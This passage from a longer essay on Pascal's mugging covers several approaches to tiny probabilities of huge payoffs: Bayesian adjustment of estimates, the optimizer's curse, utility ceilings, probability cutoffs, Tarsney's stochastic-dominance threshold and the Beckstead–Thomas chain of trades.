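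It is reasonable to assume that an estimate's error grows in proportion to its size when the estimate is a product of several guesses, because an error in any guess changes the result by a percentage. The assumption also fits the mugger, who can name any number he likes. When the error is as large as the estimate, a report of *x* is only √e, or about 1.65, times as probable if the true value is *x* as if it is 0. That is less than one bit of evidence, however large *x* is.

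More evidence can offset this reduction. If *n* independent estimates all give *x*, the variance of the combined error is *x*²/*n*, and the adjusted value becomes *x* / (1 + *x*²/*n*). A hundred independent estimates of 10 raise the adjusted value from 0.1 to 5. For estimates of 1,000, it takes a million to raise the adjusted value to half the claimed figure. Karnofsky therefore gives more weight to conclusions that rest on several unrelated lines of argument. Adding more estimates helps much less if they share a mistaken assumption.

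### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Donors usually compare many estimates and choose the highest, so the estimate they choose tends to be too high even when each estimate is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this problem its name. Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a donor who picks it should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With ten options, the expected disappointment is 1.54.

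*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that also covers options of different value. It compares the chosen option with the one that is truly best. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high and its true value is no higher, so it must be overestimated by at least as much as the best option is. The best option's error averages 0, so the chosen option's overestimate averages 0 or more.

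The disappointment is smaller when the options really differ. If their true values are −1, 0 and 1, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54. Smith and Winkler originally reported 0.22 but corrected the figure in 2007, after a reader found an error in their simulation.

They recommend the same remedy as Karnofsky, which is to combine each estimate with a prior before choosing. Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) lists Karnofsky's essay among the earlier solutions, although the essay doesn't mention the curse directly. If every estimate is equally reliable and the agent has the same prior for every option, the adjustment lowers her expectations but leaves the ranking unchanged. If reliability varies, the ranking can change. With a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 10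 with a standard error of 10 falls to about 0.1, while an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 1 falls only to 1. An agent who ranks options by their raw estimates will therefore tend to choose the ones she knows least about.

Ben-Haim asks where the prior should come from. One answer is hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the prior from the options themselves. According to a statistician's blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler used this method, and the statistician used it in a paper a year later. If the estimates for a hundred charities vary no more than their errors alone would explain, there is little sign that the charities differ, and every estimate should shrink almost to the average. The method works for a large group of similar charities whose estimates have roughly known errors, but it helps much less with a project unlike any other.

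### Extraordinary values and extraordinary errors

A prior's mean and variance don't determine how common extreme values are. Suppose an agent receives an estimate of 1,000 for an action's value, when both true values and errors usually lie within a few units of 0. Either the action's true value or the error must be extreme and, as in Hume's test for miracles, she should favour whichever is less improbable.

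How far to adjust a reported estimate depends on the tails of two distributions, one for the true value and one for the report's error. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Anthony O'Hagan studied this conflict between a report and prior expectations in the 1970s. In a normal distribution, a value more than ten standard deviations above the mean has a probability below 10^(−23). In a heavy-tailed distribution such as Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom, an extreme value ten times as large is only about a thousand times rarer. The table gives the adjusted value when both distributions are centred on 0 and have a scale of 1.

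| Estimate | Both normal | Normal prior, heavy-tailed error | Heavy-tailed prior, normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.41 | 9.59 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 | 99.96 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.004 | 999.996 |

If the prior is normal and the error is heavy-tailed, the agent ignores the report, because a huge mistake is far more likely than a huge value. If the prior is heavy-tailed and the error is normal, she accepts the report almost unchanged. She settles on 500 only when both distributions are normal, and that figure would require both the value and the error to be astronomically improbable at once.

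If both tails are heavy, the expected payoff of a larger claim depends on how fast each tail thins out. Suppose that when a claim grows tenfold, true values of that size become 1,000 times rarer and errors of that size become ten times rarer. The probability that the claim is accurate then falls a hundredfold, and its expected payoff falls tenfold. If the probability fell less than tenfold, the larger claim would be worth more. This is the same condition as in the break-even formula, with the frequency of large errors included.

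How much to discount a surprising estimate depends on how its source's errors are distributed. In a large, well-run experiment, the error is close to normal, and a surprisingly good result may deserve belief. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) analyses experiments with normal errors and a prior whose variance can differ between experiments. This gives the prior heavy tails and lets the model shrink some results much less than others. A commenter on *How much do you believe your results* similarly points out that strong shrinkage depends on the true spread of quality being about as large as the noise, which he thinks will almost never hold if quality has a heavy tail. The error in a mugger's figure, by contrast, has a very heavy tail, because nothing limits how wrong the figure can be.

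Karnofsky suggested that his analysis would also work for the logarithm of an action's value. This log-normal model has a heavier tail, and its results depend on how errors grow in percentage terms. Suppose the natural logarithm of the true value has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error in the logarithm has the same distribution. The expected value is then about 1.28 times the square root of the claim, or about 1,300 for a claim of a million and 1.3 million for a claim of a trillion. So if the error is always within a factor of three or so, the mugger can raise the expected value without limit by claiming more. If the standard deviation of the error in the logarithm instead equals the logarithm of the claim, the expected value falls back towards the prior average of 1.65 as the claim grows.

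### Whether the prior rules out great value

In *Bayesian adjustment does not defeat existential risk charity*, Steven Kaas (2013) replied at length to the choice of a normal prior. An existential risk charity tries to prevent human extinction or a comparable disaster. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, worked on such risks and funded the reply.

Kaas first explains Karnofsky's point with an invented charity. A donor thinks a donation has a 50% chance of being worth 1 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of being worth 100, and that it is otherwise worth nothing. The possibility of 1 contributes 50 times as much to the expected value as the possibility of 100. An analysis then reports a value of 100, which it is four times as likely to do if the true value is 100 as if it is 1 or 0. The possibility of 1 still contributes 12.5 times as much. The donor has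 received 2 bits of evidence, but she would need nearly 6 for the two possibilities to contribute equally.

Kaas accepts this reasoning but objects to the priors. Under Karnofsky's normal prior, a value ten standard deviations from the mean has about 10^(−22) times the probability density of a value of 0. In one of Karnofsky's examples, an estimate of 10 has an error of only 1, and the adjusted value is 5. Kaas, following Yudkowsky, answers that such an estimate should practically never occur. Under the model's assumptions, the chance of an estimate that high is less than one in a trillion, so an agent who receives one should suspect that her prior is wrong.

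Kaas also imagines a magic coin that always lands heads if humanity has a vast future that people can protect, and is otherwise fair. Most people would start to change their minds after a few dozen heads in a row. Under the normal prior, it would take 72 heads to make a value ten standard deviations out as probable as a value of 0, and about 721,000 for a value a thousand standard deviations out. He thinks nobody's past experience of charities can justify such confidence, since one person learns very little in a lifetime about efforts on a global scale.

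Kaas supposes a less extreme prior, in which the chance of an action saving at least *X* lives per million dollars is (10/*X*)^1.5. International aid that saves 1,000 lives then has a prior of one in 1,000, and an existential risk charity that saves 100,000 has a prior of one in a million. Multiplying each figure by its probability gives 1 for aid and 0.1 for the existential risk charity. The charity would need evidence ten times as strong to make up the difference. This prior satisfies the condition of a finite expectation, yet it doesn't require extraordinary evidence for a claim a hundred times as large.

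Kaas also warns against counting the prior twice. If a careful analyst has already reduced a raw estimate of 10 to 5, a donor has no good reason to halve it again to 2.5. People who publish estimates seldom make clear how much they have already reduced them out of scepticism.

Karnofsky answered in the comments that Kaas had misread him. He didn't believe that priors rule out high value, and he agreed with the title of Kaas's reply. In his view, the adjustment defeats the case for a charity that relies on the size of the stakes and gives no strong argument that it can make a difference. He added that a low prior can be easy to overcome. If someone picks a random whole number up to 10^100 and announces it, one report is enough to raise that number's probability from 10^(−100) to more than a half.

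The example shows that an agent with a tiny prior can still be persuaded by evidence, but the example is more like the library card than a charity's estimate. Mistakes in a charity's estimate, unlike misread digits, are likely to lead to the same conclusion, that the charity does a great deal of good.

Karnofsky also said that his prior was for how much better one action is than another, not for the number of lives an action saves. Helping one person also affects others, and those effects might include a minute chance of changing the distant future. If so, malaria nets have a small share in the same enormous stakes, so the gap between them and an existential risk charity is narrower than it looks. Kaas considers this but finds the share very small, because he thinks economic growth affects when people settle space much more than whether they survive to do it.

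Neither Karnofsky nor Kaas thinks that a huge possible payoff is enough to justify a donation or to disqualify one. Karnofsky's moderate position fits Kaas's prior better than his own normally distributed prior, which almost rules out values he says are still possible. They still disagree about how many bits of evidence a good argument provides when nobody has been able to test its conclusion.

### Mistakes about one's own expected utilities

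An agent's own estimates need adjusting too. In Russell's dialogue, Arnauld explains to Pascal why he should expect to overestimate tiny probabilities. People probably misjudge these by factors of ten, and are about as likely to guess too high as too low. If the true probability is 10^(−15) and the guesses are 10^(−16), 10^(−15) and 10^(−14), their average is 3.7 × 10^(−15), nearly four times too high. Guesses that are unbiased in orders of magnitude therefore overstate expected utility on average.

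Pascal should sometimes raise his estimate instead of lowering it. The same asymmetry applies to the true probabilities, since a few unusually honest muggers raise the average more than a few unusually dishonest ones lower it. Suppose the true probabilities and his errors both follow log-normal distributions with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. He should then lower only the estimates that are more than about 14 times the median of his prior, and raise the rest. The strange plan to pay the least trustworthy muggers comes from raising those estimates.

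A large enough promise still outweighs any such correction, but Arnauld distinguishes this theoretical problem from a practical one. He imagines people in the twenty-first century who must choose between nets that protect children from deadly fevers and a speculative project to build machines that could benefit far more people. They estimate the benefits as honestly as they can, and nobody is adjusting the promise to overcome their caution. If the project looks only a hundred times better than the nets, and they tend to overestimate its chances a thousandfold, correcting for the error would lead them to buy the nets.

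## Where a line between ordinary and huge utilities could be drawn

Arnauld's correction helps people choose between the nets and the machines, but it doesn't address the theoretical problem. XiXiDu proposed instead to stop multiplying at some point and refuse to follow the theory further. The limit could be on the size of the payoff, on how much any payoff is worth to the agent, or on how improbable an outcome can be before she ignores it.

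### Infinite payoffs and googolplexes

Standard decision theory has a line between finite and infinite payoffs. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, explain it with an imaginary dial. Suppose an agent prefers salvation to a dollar and a dollar to nothing. She faces a gamble that yields either salvation or nothing, and the dial sets the probability of salvation. Classical versions of expected utility theory include a continuity axiom, which requires that at some setting she values the gamble at exactly one dollar. If salvation has infinite utility, no such setting exists, because the gamble is worth more than a dollar at every probability above zero and worth nothing at zero.

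Infinite utilities also make the theory useless as a guide to action. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to wager for God is half as likely to get an infinite reward as someone who simply wagers, but half of infinity is still infinity, so their expected utilities are equal. The same is true of someone who will wager only if her ticket wins a million-ticket lottery.

These are good reasons to keep infinities out of the calculation, but they don't help against a mugger whose offers are finite. Hájek and Jackson point out that even Pascal's original wager doesn't need an infinite prize, because it only has to persuade people who exist. There are finitely many of them, so there is a smallest positive probability that any of them gives to God's existence. If that probability is one in 10^30 and wagering means giving up one unit of utility, any prize above 10^30 units is enough to persuade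 them all.

The line is also hard to defend for someone who accepts long shots at finite payoffs. Philosophers use the word "fanaticism" for the view that any chance of a finite payoff, however tiny, is better than a sure but smaller good if the payoff is large enough. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that if a fanatic prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of some vast finite payoff to a sure good, she should also prefer the same chance of an infinite payoff. Nobody can be completely certain that infinite value is impossible, and it would be suspiciously convenient if the chances of bringing it about always cancelled exactly. If the fanatic's theory doesn't cover infinite utilities, that is a limitation of the theory and gives her no reason to care less about an infinite payoff.

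In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky draws a line within the finite numbers, between quantities up to about 10^80, which he calls "small large numbers", and numbers like a googolplex that take at least two exponentiations to write. He draws it there because the complexity prior shrinks only as a single exponential of a hypothesis's length, so numbers of the second kind can grow faster than the prior shrinks. If a hypothesis takes more than 266 bits, its prior is low enough to offset a promise of 10^80.

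The boundary depends on the hypothesis, and is about 10^120 for one of 400 bits and about 10^301 for one of 1,000 bits, still far below a googolplex. The line therefore separates payoffs that a simplicity prior can handle from those it can't. An agent who gets her probabilities some other way will run into trouble at a different size of payoff, as Bostrom's Pascal did at 10^18 happy days. Yudkowsky says he would give a random person less than one chance in 10^18 of being a Matrix Lord.

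Yudkowsky also wants the line because he thinks people have misused his term "Pascal's mugging", which he regrets coining. They apply it to any charitable proposal with high stakes, even if its chance of success isn't low. If people on Earth now can affect the whole future of the visible universe, he expects them to find many medium-sized chances of doing so, and they needn't worry about tiny ones. This helps in deciding whether a proposal raises the theoretical problem, but not in deciding what to do with a promise that does.

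### A ceiling on utility

An agent could accept that payoffs have no limit and deny that her utility grows with them forever. Suppose no outcome can be worth more to her than *B* units. A chance *p* of any payoff is then worth at most *p* × *B*, so no promise justifies paying *c* when

*p* < *c* / *B*

If someone values five dollars at a thousandth of a life and her ceiling equals the value of 10 billion lives, she should keep her money whenever the probability of the payoff is below 10^(−13). Bostrom's Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, so he should keep it if his ceiling is below 10^16 happy days, or about 27 trillion years of happiness.

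Utility needn't stop rising suddenly. A simple curve that levels off is

*u*(*N*) = *B* × *N* / (*N* + *B*)

Under this function, a promise much smaller than *B* is worth nearly its face value, a promise of *B* is worth half the ceiling, and further increases add less and less. Replacing *N* with *u*(*N*) in the break-even formula gives the evidence needed to act. The table uses a price of 1, a ceiling of a million, and the priors *k*/*N*^*a* with *k* = 1/1000.

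| Promise *N* | Utility | Evidence to act, *a* = 1/2 | Evidence to act, *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 999 | 32 | 1,001 |
| 10^6 | 500,000 | 2 | 2,000 |
| 10^9 | 999,001 | 32 | about a million |
| 10^12 | almost 1,000,000 | 1,000 | about a billion |

Without the ceiling, the last column would stay at 1,000, and the column for *a* = 1/2 would fall from 32 to 1/1,000. With the ceiling, the evidence required in both columns rises once the promise is well past a million. The maxim about extraordinary claims now holds for action as long as the prior keeps falling, even if it falls more slowly than the promise grows. If the prior levels off at some probability *q*, the evidence required levels off too, at *c* / (*q* × *B*).

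The line between ordinary and huge utilities is gradual, and its position depends on what the agent values. The writer Alice Blair defends a ceiling with the intuition that things can't get better and better without end. That intuition is widely shared, but it doesn't determine where the ceiling is, and neither do the usual foundations of expected utility theory. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, points out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require an agent who cares only about saving lives to maximize the expectation of *some* function that rises with the number saved. The function may have a ceiling at any height.

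A low ceiling on utility leads to bad choices in ordinary cases. An agent who satisfies the axioms will prefer a 51% chance of saving 10 lives to a 50% chance of saving 1,000 if saving 10 already brings her within 1% of her ceiling. A very high ceiling gives little protection against muggers. If it equals the value of 10^52 lives, a figure Bostrom has used for the population that civilization might one day support, she would give a mugger five dollars for only a 10^(−55) chance of a payoff that large.

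A ceiling on the total good can also lead an agent to choose something that is worse for one person and better for nobody. Suppose she adds up the extra years of life that people receive and assigns a total of *T* years the utility *T* / (*T* + 10). She can use a coin toss to give Ann and Bob ten extra years each on heads and nothing on tails, or to give Ann ten years on heads and Bob nine on tails. Ann's prospects are the same in both arrangements, but Bob's are worse in the second. The total is 20 or 0 in the first arrangement and 10 or 9 in the second, so the expected utilities are about 0.33 and 0.49. She chooses the second because this utility function makes her averse to risk in the total.

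Applying the ceiling to everything good in the world creates a further problem. With the curve in the table and a trillion happy lives already in existence, adding one more is worth about a trillionth of what it would be worth in an empty world. She would therefore have to estimate how many happy lives exist elsewhere in the universe before deciding whether to pull a child out of a pond. She could apply the ceiling only to the good that each of her own actions does, but then a mugger can again break his promise into pieces. A single promise of 10^12 units is worth just under a million to her, while a million separate promises of a million units are worth 500,000 each, or 500 billion in total.

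Utilities need a lower bound as well as an upper one, because a mugger can make threats as well as promises. A powerful enough mugger could threaten to change what an agent wants, for example by giving her a limitless craving for staples and then withholding them. The agent can limit how much she cares now about that future frustration, but it is strange to put a small finite value on an experience that she would find limitlessly bad while having it.

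### Probabilities too small to count

Limits on probability are older than limits on utility. In 1714 Nicolaus Bernoulli, who devised the St Petersburg gamble, suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. An agent who ignores payoffs less probable than one in a thousand values the gamble at 9 units, because each payoff she still counts adds one unit to its expected value. She values it at 19 if the cutoff is one in a million and 29 if it is one in a billion. Hájek and Jackson say that most people wouldn't pay more than $20 to play.

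Bernoulli looked for the level of "moral impossibility", below which a probability is too small to matter. Neugebauer (2010), in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, varied the length of the gamble in an experiment to find where people place this level. Neugebauer reports support for Bernoulli's conjecture that people neglect very improbable events. Such an experiment can show how people value gambles, but not whether they are right to value them that way.

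The philosopher Bradley Monton revived Bernoulli's rule in 2019 under the name "Nicolausian discounting". Nicholas Smith had defended a more cautious version in 2014. Under Smith's principle, as Hájek and Jackson quote it, every lottery has some probability above zero below which an agent may ignore outcomes. The principle doesn't specify this cutoff, which can differ between lotteries.

The problem arises even without a mugger. Hájek and Jackson imagine picking a stranger out of a stadium crowd. There is some chance that this stranger, too, would repay a wallet with a quadrillion happy days, so the same reasoning would favor giving him the wallet even if he doesn't ask for it. Rounding such chances down to zero avoids this conclusion, which is part of the rule's appeal.

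A cutoff also changes how much evidence an agent needs. Call the cutoff ε. She ignores a promise until its probability reaches ε, so the evidence must have a likelihood ratio of at least

*L* = ε / π(*N*)

For promises larger than *c*/ε, this requirement is stricter than breaking even. With a cutoff of one in a billion, Bostrom's Pascal needs a likelihood ratio of 10 million, or about 23 bits of evidence, before he considers the mugger's offer. He needs another 30 bits to believe it. The gap between the evidence needed to consider an offer and the evidence needed to believe it no longer widens as the promise grows, so a promise that is harder to believe is also harder to act on.

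The value of the offer jumps at the cutoff. A promise of 10^18 days is worth nothing to Pascal if its probability is just below one in a billion, but it is worth a billion days if the probability is just above. A mugger who can raise the probability of his promise slightly above the cutoff can name whatever number of days he likes. The rule therefore protects an agent from unsupported promises but not from those with modest support.

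### Where people already act on small chances

Kaj Sotala has proposed a cutoff based on the length of a life. An agent may ignore an event if she should expect it to happen less than once in her lifetime, counting every occasion on which it could. The reasoning is that maximizing expected value gives good results on average for someone who makes the same kind of bet often enough, but this is no reason to take a bet she will probably never win. Someone who faces a kind of gamble once a day for 80 years faces it about 29,000 times, so her cutoff is a probability of about one in 29,000.

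Taken literally, the rule would make seat belts pointless, because hardly anyone should expect to be in even one fatal crash. Sotala allows cautious people to set the threshold below one expected occurrence, but then the cutoff depends on how cautious they are. An agent who cares about others has no obvious reason to stop counting at her own death, since other people will make similar bets. The rule also appeals to long-run averages, but Tarsney reports a general consensus that such arguments fail even to justify maximizing expected value, partly because they assume an infinite series of gambles, which nobody faces.

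People routinely act on much smaller probabilities than one in 29,000. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failure causes a fatal crash in fewer than one in a million flights. Airlines still train pilots to land with the remaining engine, although each hour of practice lowers the risk of a fatal crash by only a small fraction of one in a million. Astronomers look for asteroids that could devastate the Earth, although the chance of such an impact is between one in a million and one in ten million per century. Hardly anyone considers this search a case of Pascal's mugging. Some of these precautions may cost more than they are worth, but we would have to multiply probabilities by payoffs to find that out, so we couldn't ignore the risks from the start.

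Elections make any fixed cutoff look arbitrary. In an electorate of more than ten million, a voter's chance of casting the deciding vote is typically below one in a million. If the electorate doubles, this chance roughly halves, but twice as many people benefit if the better party wins. Someone who thinks it worth voting for the sake of others in a country of ten million therefore has about as much reason to vote in a country of a billion.

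In public arguments, people sometimes use the label "Pascal's mugging" for chances that are not even small. The essay *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* complains that many LessWrong readers applied it to the argument that insects matter because there is a 10% chance that they feel intense pain. The essay advises being very wary of using the label to dismiss any risk above one in 10,000. This is a modest limit. Yet even Sotala's rule, assuming one gamble a day, stays within it only for people who live past 27.

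A defender of cutoffs can answer that airline risks and muggers' promises differ in more than size. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes low objective chances from low credences, which reflect the agent's uncertainty about what the world is like. The chance of engine failure can be estimated by counting how many engines fail, but Pascal has no such data behind his probability for the Operator of the Seventh Dimension. If he rounds down only low credences, he can still wear a seat belt on a plane and refuse to pay the mugger. The distinction fits most people's reactions, but he still has to choose a threshold, and Rethink Priorities lists that choice among the main objections to rounding down.

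A case that Hájek and Jackson credit to Kaczmarek also suggests that size isn't the only difference. A warlord has a medicine that could save millions of lives, and will release it if the agent gives up her wallet and it snows in Los Angeles next week. Paying seems more reasonable here than in the alley, even though snow there is extremely unlikely. Monton, Smith and others have suggested that we may ignore far-fetched possibilities, and snow in Los Angeles isn't far-fetched the way a seventh dimension is. But an agent then needs a test for far-fetchedness that doesn't rule out physics that is surprising but true, and Hájek and Jackson judge that most attempts of this kind create paradoxes of their own.

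### Ten small risks in place of one

A cutoff applies to the probability of an outcome, so its effect depends on what counts as one outcome. Suppose an engineer ignores any risk below one in a million, and a reactor has exactly a one-in-a-million chance of melting down this year. That risk isn't below her cutoff, so she should take it into account. But if she lists ten different ways the meltdown could happen, each with a one-in-ten-million chance, she will ignore all of them, even though the total risk is the same.

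Pruss (2022) describes a game in which a machine picks a whole number at random from −1 up to some large number, and the player receives that many dollars. If the largest number is two million, the average prize is about a million dollars and the player can lose at most one dollar. Yet each result has a probability of less than one in two million, so a player who ignores probabilities below one in a million ignores every result and sees no reason to play. Pruss is sympathetic to neglecting small probabilities but takes the game to show that the rule needs amending.

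One repair, called tail discounting, ranks the outcomes from worst to best and discards outcomes from each end for as long as the combined probability of those discarded stays below the cutoff. In Pruss's game, the agent discards the two largest prizes and the two smallest, and the game remains well worth playing. For the reactor, she adds up the probabilities of the ten ways it could melt down, because they are equally bad and so sit together at one end of the ranking.

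Tail discounting doesn't settle how to divide up a series of choices. Suppose crossing a road without looking has an eight-in-a-million chance of causing a serious injury. Someone with a cutoff of one in 100,000 can ignore that risk every time. If she crosses once a day for 80 years, though, her chance of at least one such injury is about one in five. She can avoid this by applying the cutoff to her whole policy for crossing roads, but then she has to decide which choices belong to one policy, and that decision determines whether she looks before crossing.

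The same difficulty arises when many people share a task. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* rejects the claim that nobody should work on preventing an AI catastrophe because each person has little chance of making the difference. If a cutoff applied to each person's effect rather than their combined effect, everyone could decline to help, and then nobody would be working to prevent the catastrophe.

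Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists further problems with excluding improbable states. An agent who excludes them is indifferent between a small excluded risk and a much smaller one, and between an excluded risk of a bad outcome and the same risk of a far worse one. She also won't bet on an excluded state at any odds. If she is willing to bet against one, she can lose a fortune. Suppose she ignores chances of one in ten million and agrees, for a penny, to insure a stranger against a $10 million loss that has that probability. She thinks she has gained a penny, but her expected loss is about a dollar. If ten million strangers with independent risks buy the same policy, she collects $100,000 and should expect to pay out $10 million.

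According to Hájek and Jackson, Kosonen argues that discounting small probabilities leaves an agent open to money pumps, series of trades that the agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss. They also list Isaacs (2016) among the critics of Smith's principle. Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise version of the rule, including tail discounting, either still requires agents to chase very small chances of enormous payoffs or gives them cyclic preferences. Agents with cyclic preferences prefer one gamble to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Letting the cutoff vary with the context doesn't avoid the problem.

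A cutoff creates a jump where the line is drawn, and it moves the point at which fanaticism starts without removing fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas examine a refined version of Smith's and Monton's view as part of a more general argument that uses a chain of small trades.

### Uncertainty about everything else

Tarsney limits how much small probabilities count without requiring anyone to ignore them. He starts from stochastic dominance, a principle much weaker than maximizing expected utility. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, *Christian Tarsney on future bias and a possible solution to moral fanaticism*, he illustrates this with two tickets for the same coin toss. One pays a dollar on heads, and the other pays two dollars on tails. The second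 ticket dominates the first, although the first pays more if the coin lands heads.

By itself, the dominance principle seems too weak to guide most decisions. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of saving two lives or killing one person. Compared with doing nothing, gambling gives a better chance of saving two people but a worse chance of avoiding any deaths, so neither option dominates. Dominance therefore allows either choice, even though the gamble saves more lives in expectation.

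This changes if the agent cares about the total value in the world and is unsure how much the rest of the world contains. For any given total, the gamble helps the world reach it if she wins and the rest of the world falls short by no more than two lives. It prevents the world from reaching it if she loses and the rest of the world would have reached it with less than one life to spare. The helpful range is twice as wide as the harmful one. If her uncertainty is spread out enough that no amount in these ranges is more than twice as probable as another, the gamble raises the chance of reaching any given total, and so it dominates doing nothing.

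Tarsney calculates how close this comes to maximizing expected value. He supposes that she is 95% confident that the value of the rest of the world lies within a range of 1,000 lives. The gamble still has an even chance of losing one life, but it now has probability *p* of saving two and otherwise changes nothing. Its expected value is positive when *p* is above 0.25, and it dominates doing nothing when *p* is above about 0.2523. If the gamble could instead save 2,000 lives, its expected value would be positive when *p* is above 0.00025, but it would dominate only above about 0.0030, which is twelve times as high. The threshold for dominance is therefore close to the threshold for positive expected value in moderate gambles but much higher in long shots, so dominance requires taking long shots much less often.

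For a very large payoff, the requirement hardly depends on its size. Let a safe option save *s* lives for certain, and let a long shot produce an astronomical number with probability *p*. The safe option helps the world reach a given total if the rest of the world falls short by no more than *s*. The long shot helps only if it succeeds, so it can't raise the chance of reaching any total by more than *p*. If *R* is the width of the middle half of her uncertainty about the rest of the world, the long shot can dominate only when *p* is above roughly

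*s* / *R*

If the safe option offers 10 lives for certain and *R* is a billion lives, the threshold is about one in 100 million, whether the long shot promises 10^52 lives or infinitely many. Tarsney's threshold applies to the combined probability of a set of outcomes, so describing one risk as ten separate risks makes no difference.

Tarsney says that his threshold sets no general level below which people may ignore probabilities, though some readers have drawn a practical cutoff of about one in a billion from this work. That figure appears in an example where an agent can either save 100 lives for certain or lower the probability of an existential catastrophe by one in a billion. The second option is likely to dominate if *R* is well above 10^11 lives. Tarsney thinks our uncertainty about the whole universe could easily be that large, since nobody knows how big the universe is or how many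 of its planets have inhabitants.

The threshold therefore falls as an agent becomes more uncertain. If *R* were 10^30 lives, a chance of one in 10^28 could oblige her to give up saving 10 people. Tarsney accepts that some gambles that look like muggings may be compulsory. He doesn't think this would be a reason to doubt his principle, because he finds the case for dominance much stronger than our intuitions about tiny probabilities. The example may make others less confident that distant planets should affect which charity they support. Someone who cares only about the difference she makes has no such background uncertainty, so she has no such obligations.

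Bostrom's Pascal thinks mainly about his own happiness. If the middle half of his probability distribution for how many happy days he has left spans 10,000 days, his threshold for a wallet worth one day is roughly one in 10,000. The probability that the mugger will keep his promise, 10^(−16), is far below that threshold, and promising more can't raise it above the threshold. The mugger would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about a trillion, or 40 bits, before Pascal could be obliged to pay. With less evidence, Pascal may either keep his wallet or hand it over, because neither choice dominates the other.

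## The argument from small steps against any line

Suppose an agent draws a line between ordinary and huge utilities, or between probabilities that count and probabilities that don't. Beckstead and Thomas argue that wherever the line falls, an agent who respects it must turn down a trade that looks obviously good. Their argument uses only a chain of small trades, so it also applies to people who reject expected utility theory.

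### A thousand good trades

In their story, a dying man receives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. The man accepts, and the devil then offers a hundred years at a probability another 0.1% lower. After 50,000 swaps, the man holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and he dies that night.

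A shorter chain starts with a guaranteed good of size 1, such as one year of happy life. Each trade multiplies the payoff by 10 and the probability by 0.99.

| Trades made | Payoff | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99% |
| 10 | 10^10 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 36.6% |
| 500 | 10^500 | 0.66% |
| 1,000 | 10^1000 | 0.0043% |

Every trade multiplies the expected payoff by 9.9, but people can find it attractive without calculating that, because it offers ten times as much for a chance that is only 1% smaller. Yet the last ticket has about 4 chances in 100,000 of paying anything, and most people would rather keep the certain good. If the trades continue, the probability falls below 10^(−16), the chance Bostrom's Pascal gave of the mugger keeping his promise, at the 3,666th trade. Someone who takes every trade therefore ends up with an offer much like the mugger's.

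Yudkowsky devised an earlier form of the problem from an argument by Wei Dai. *Lifespan Dilemma*, by steven0461 and Yudkowsky, describes an agent who can either probably live for a very long time, say 10^(10^10) years, or accept almost certain death with one chance in 10^1000 of living unimaginably longer. The first option seems better however long a life the second promises. But if the second promises a long enough life, a chain of small steps connects the two. If each step cuts the chance of survival by 1% relative to the previous step, the chain has about 229,000 steps.

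### Taking every trade, refusing one, or denying that they add up

"Better than" is transitive if, whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C. If it is transitive and every trade is an improvement, the last ticket must be better than the first. An agent must therefore accept this conclusion, refuse one of the trades, or give up transitivity.

Beckstead and Thomas use "recklessness" for the willingness to give up a sure good for a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. This is nearly the same as fanaticism, the view that at any probability above zero, a chance of a large enough finite payoff is better than a sure good.

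They call the refusal "timidity". On a timid theory, there is a point at which a slight loss of probability outweighs any finite increase in the payoff. The argument still works if 1% counts as more than a slight loss, because the devil can offer more steps of a millionth of 1% each. A timid agent must still refuse one of them, however much the devil adds to the payoff.

Ceilings on utility and probability cutoffs are both forms of timidity, but they stop the chain at very different places. Suppose an agent's utility follows the curve *B* × *N* / (*N* + *B*), with a ceiling *B* of a million. After eight trades, she has a 92% chance of 10^8 units, a payoff worth 99.01% of her ceiling. The ninth trade would reduce her chance by 1% of its current value. No payoff can be worth more than the ceiling, so the devil can't offer enough to make up for this.

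An agent who has no ceiling but ignores probabilities below one in a billion makes 2,061 trades before refusing. By then her ticket has barely more than a one-in-a-billion chance of paying off. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a long shot just above a cutoff is hardly less objectionable than one just below it.

An agent who gives up transitivity can say each trade is an improvement but the last ticket isn't better than the first. If she also says the first is better than the last, her preferences are cyclic and the devil can exploit them. He leads her through the thousand trades, sells her the original ticket back for a small fee, and starts again. She could protect herself by refusing to begin, but then she would be turning down what she considers an improvement. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour giving up transitivity, although they think it reasonable to become more confident in that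 response when the alternatives look so bad.

### What a timid agent must refuse

A defender of timidity might say that losing 1% of the chance matters a great deal when the payoff is enormous. Beckstead and Thomas answer with a raffle in which each step puts only one life at risk. There is a 10% chance of drawing a golden ticket, which triggers a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. Suppose a timid theory implies that no payoff at a 9.9% chance, however large, would be better than this one.

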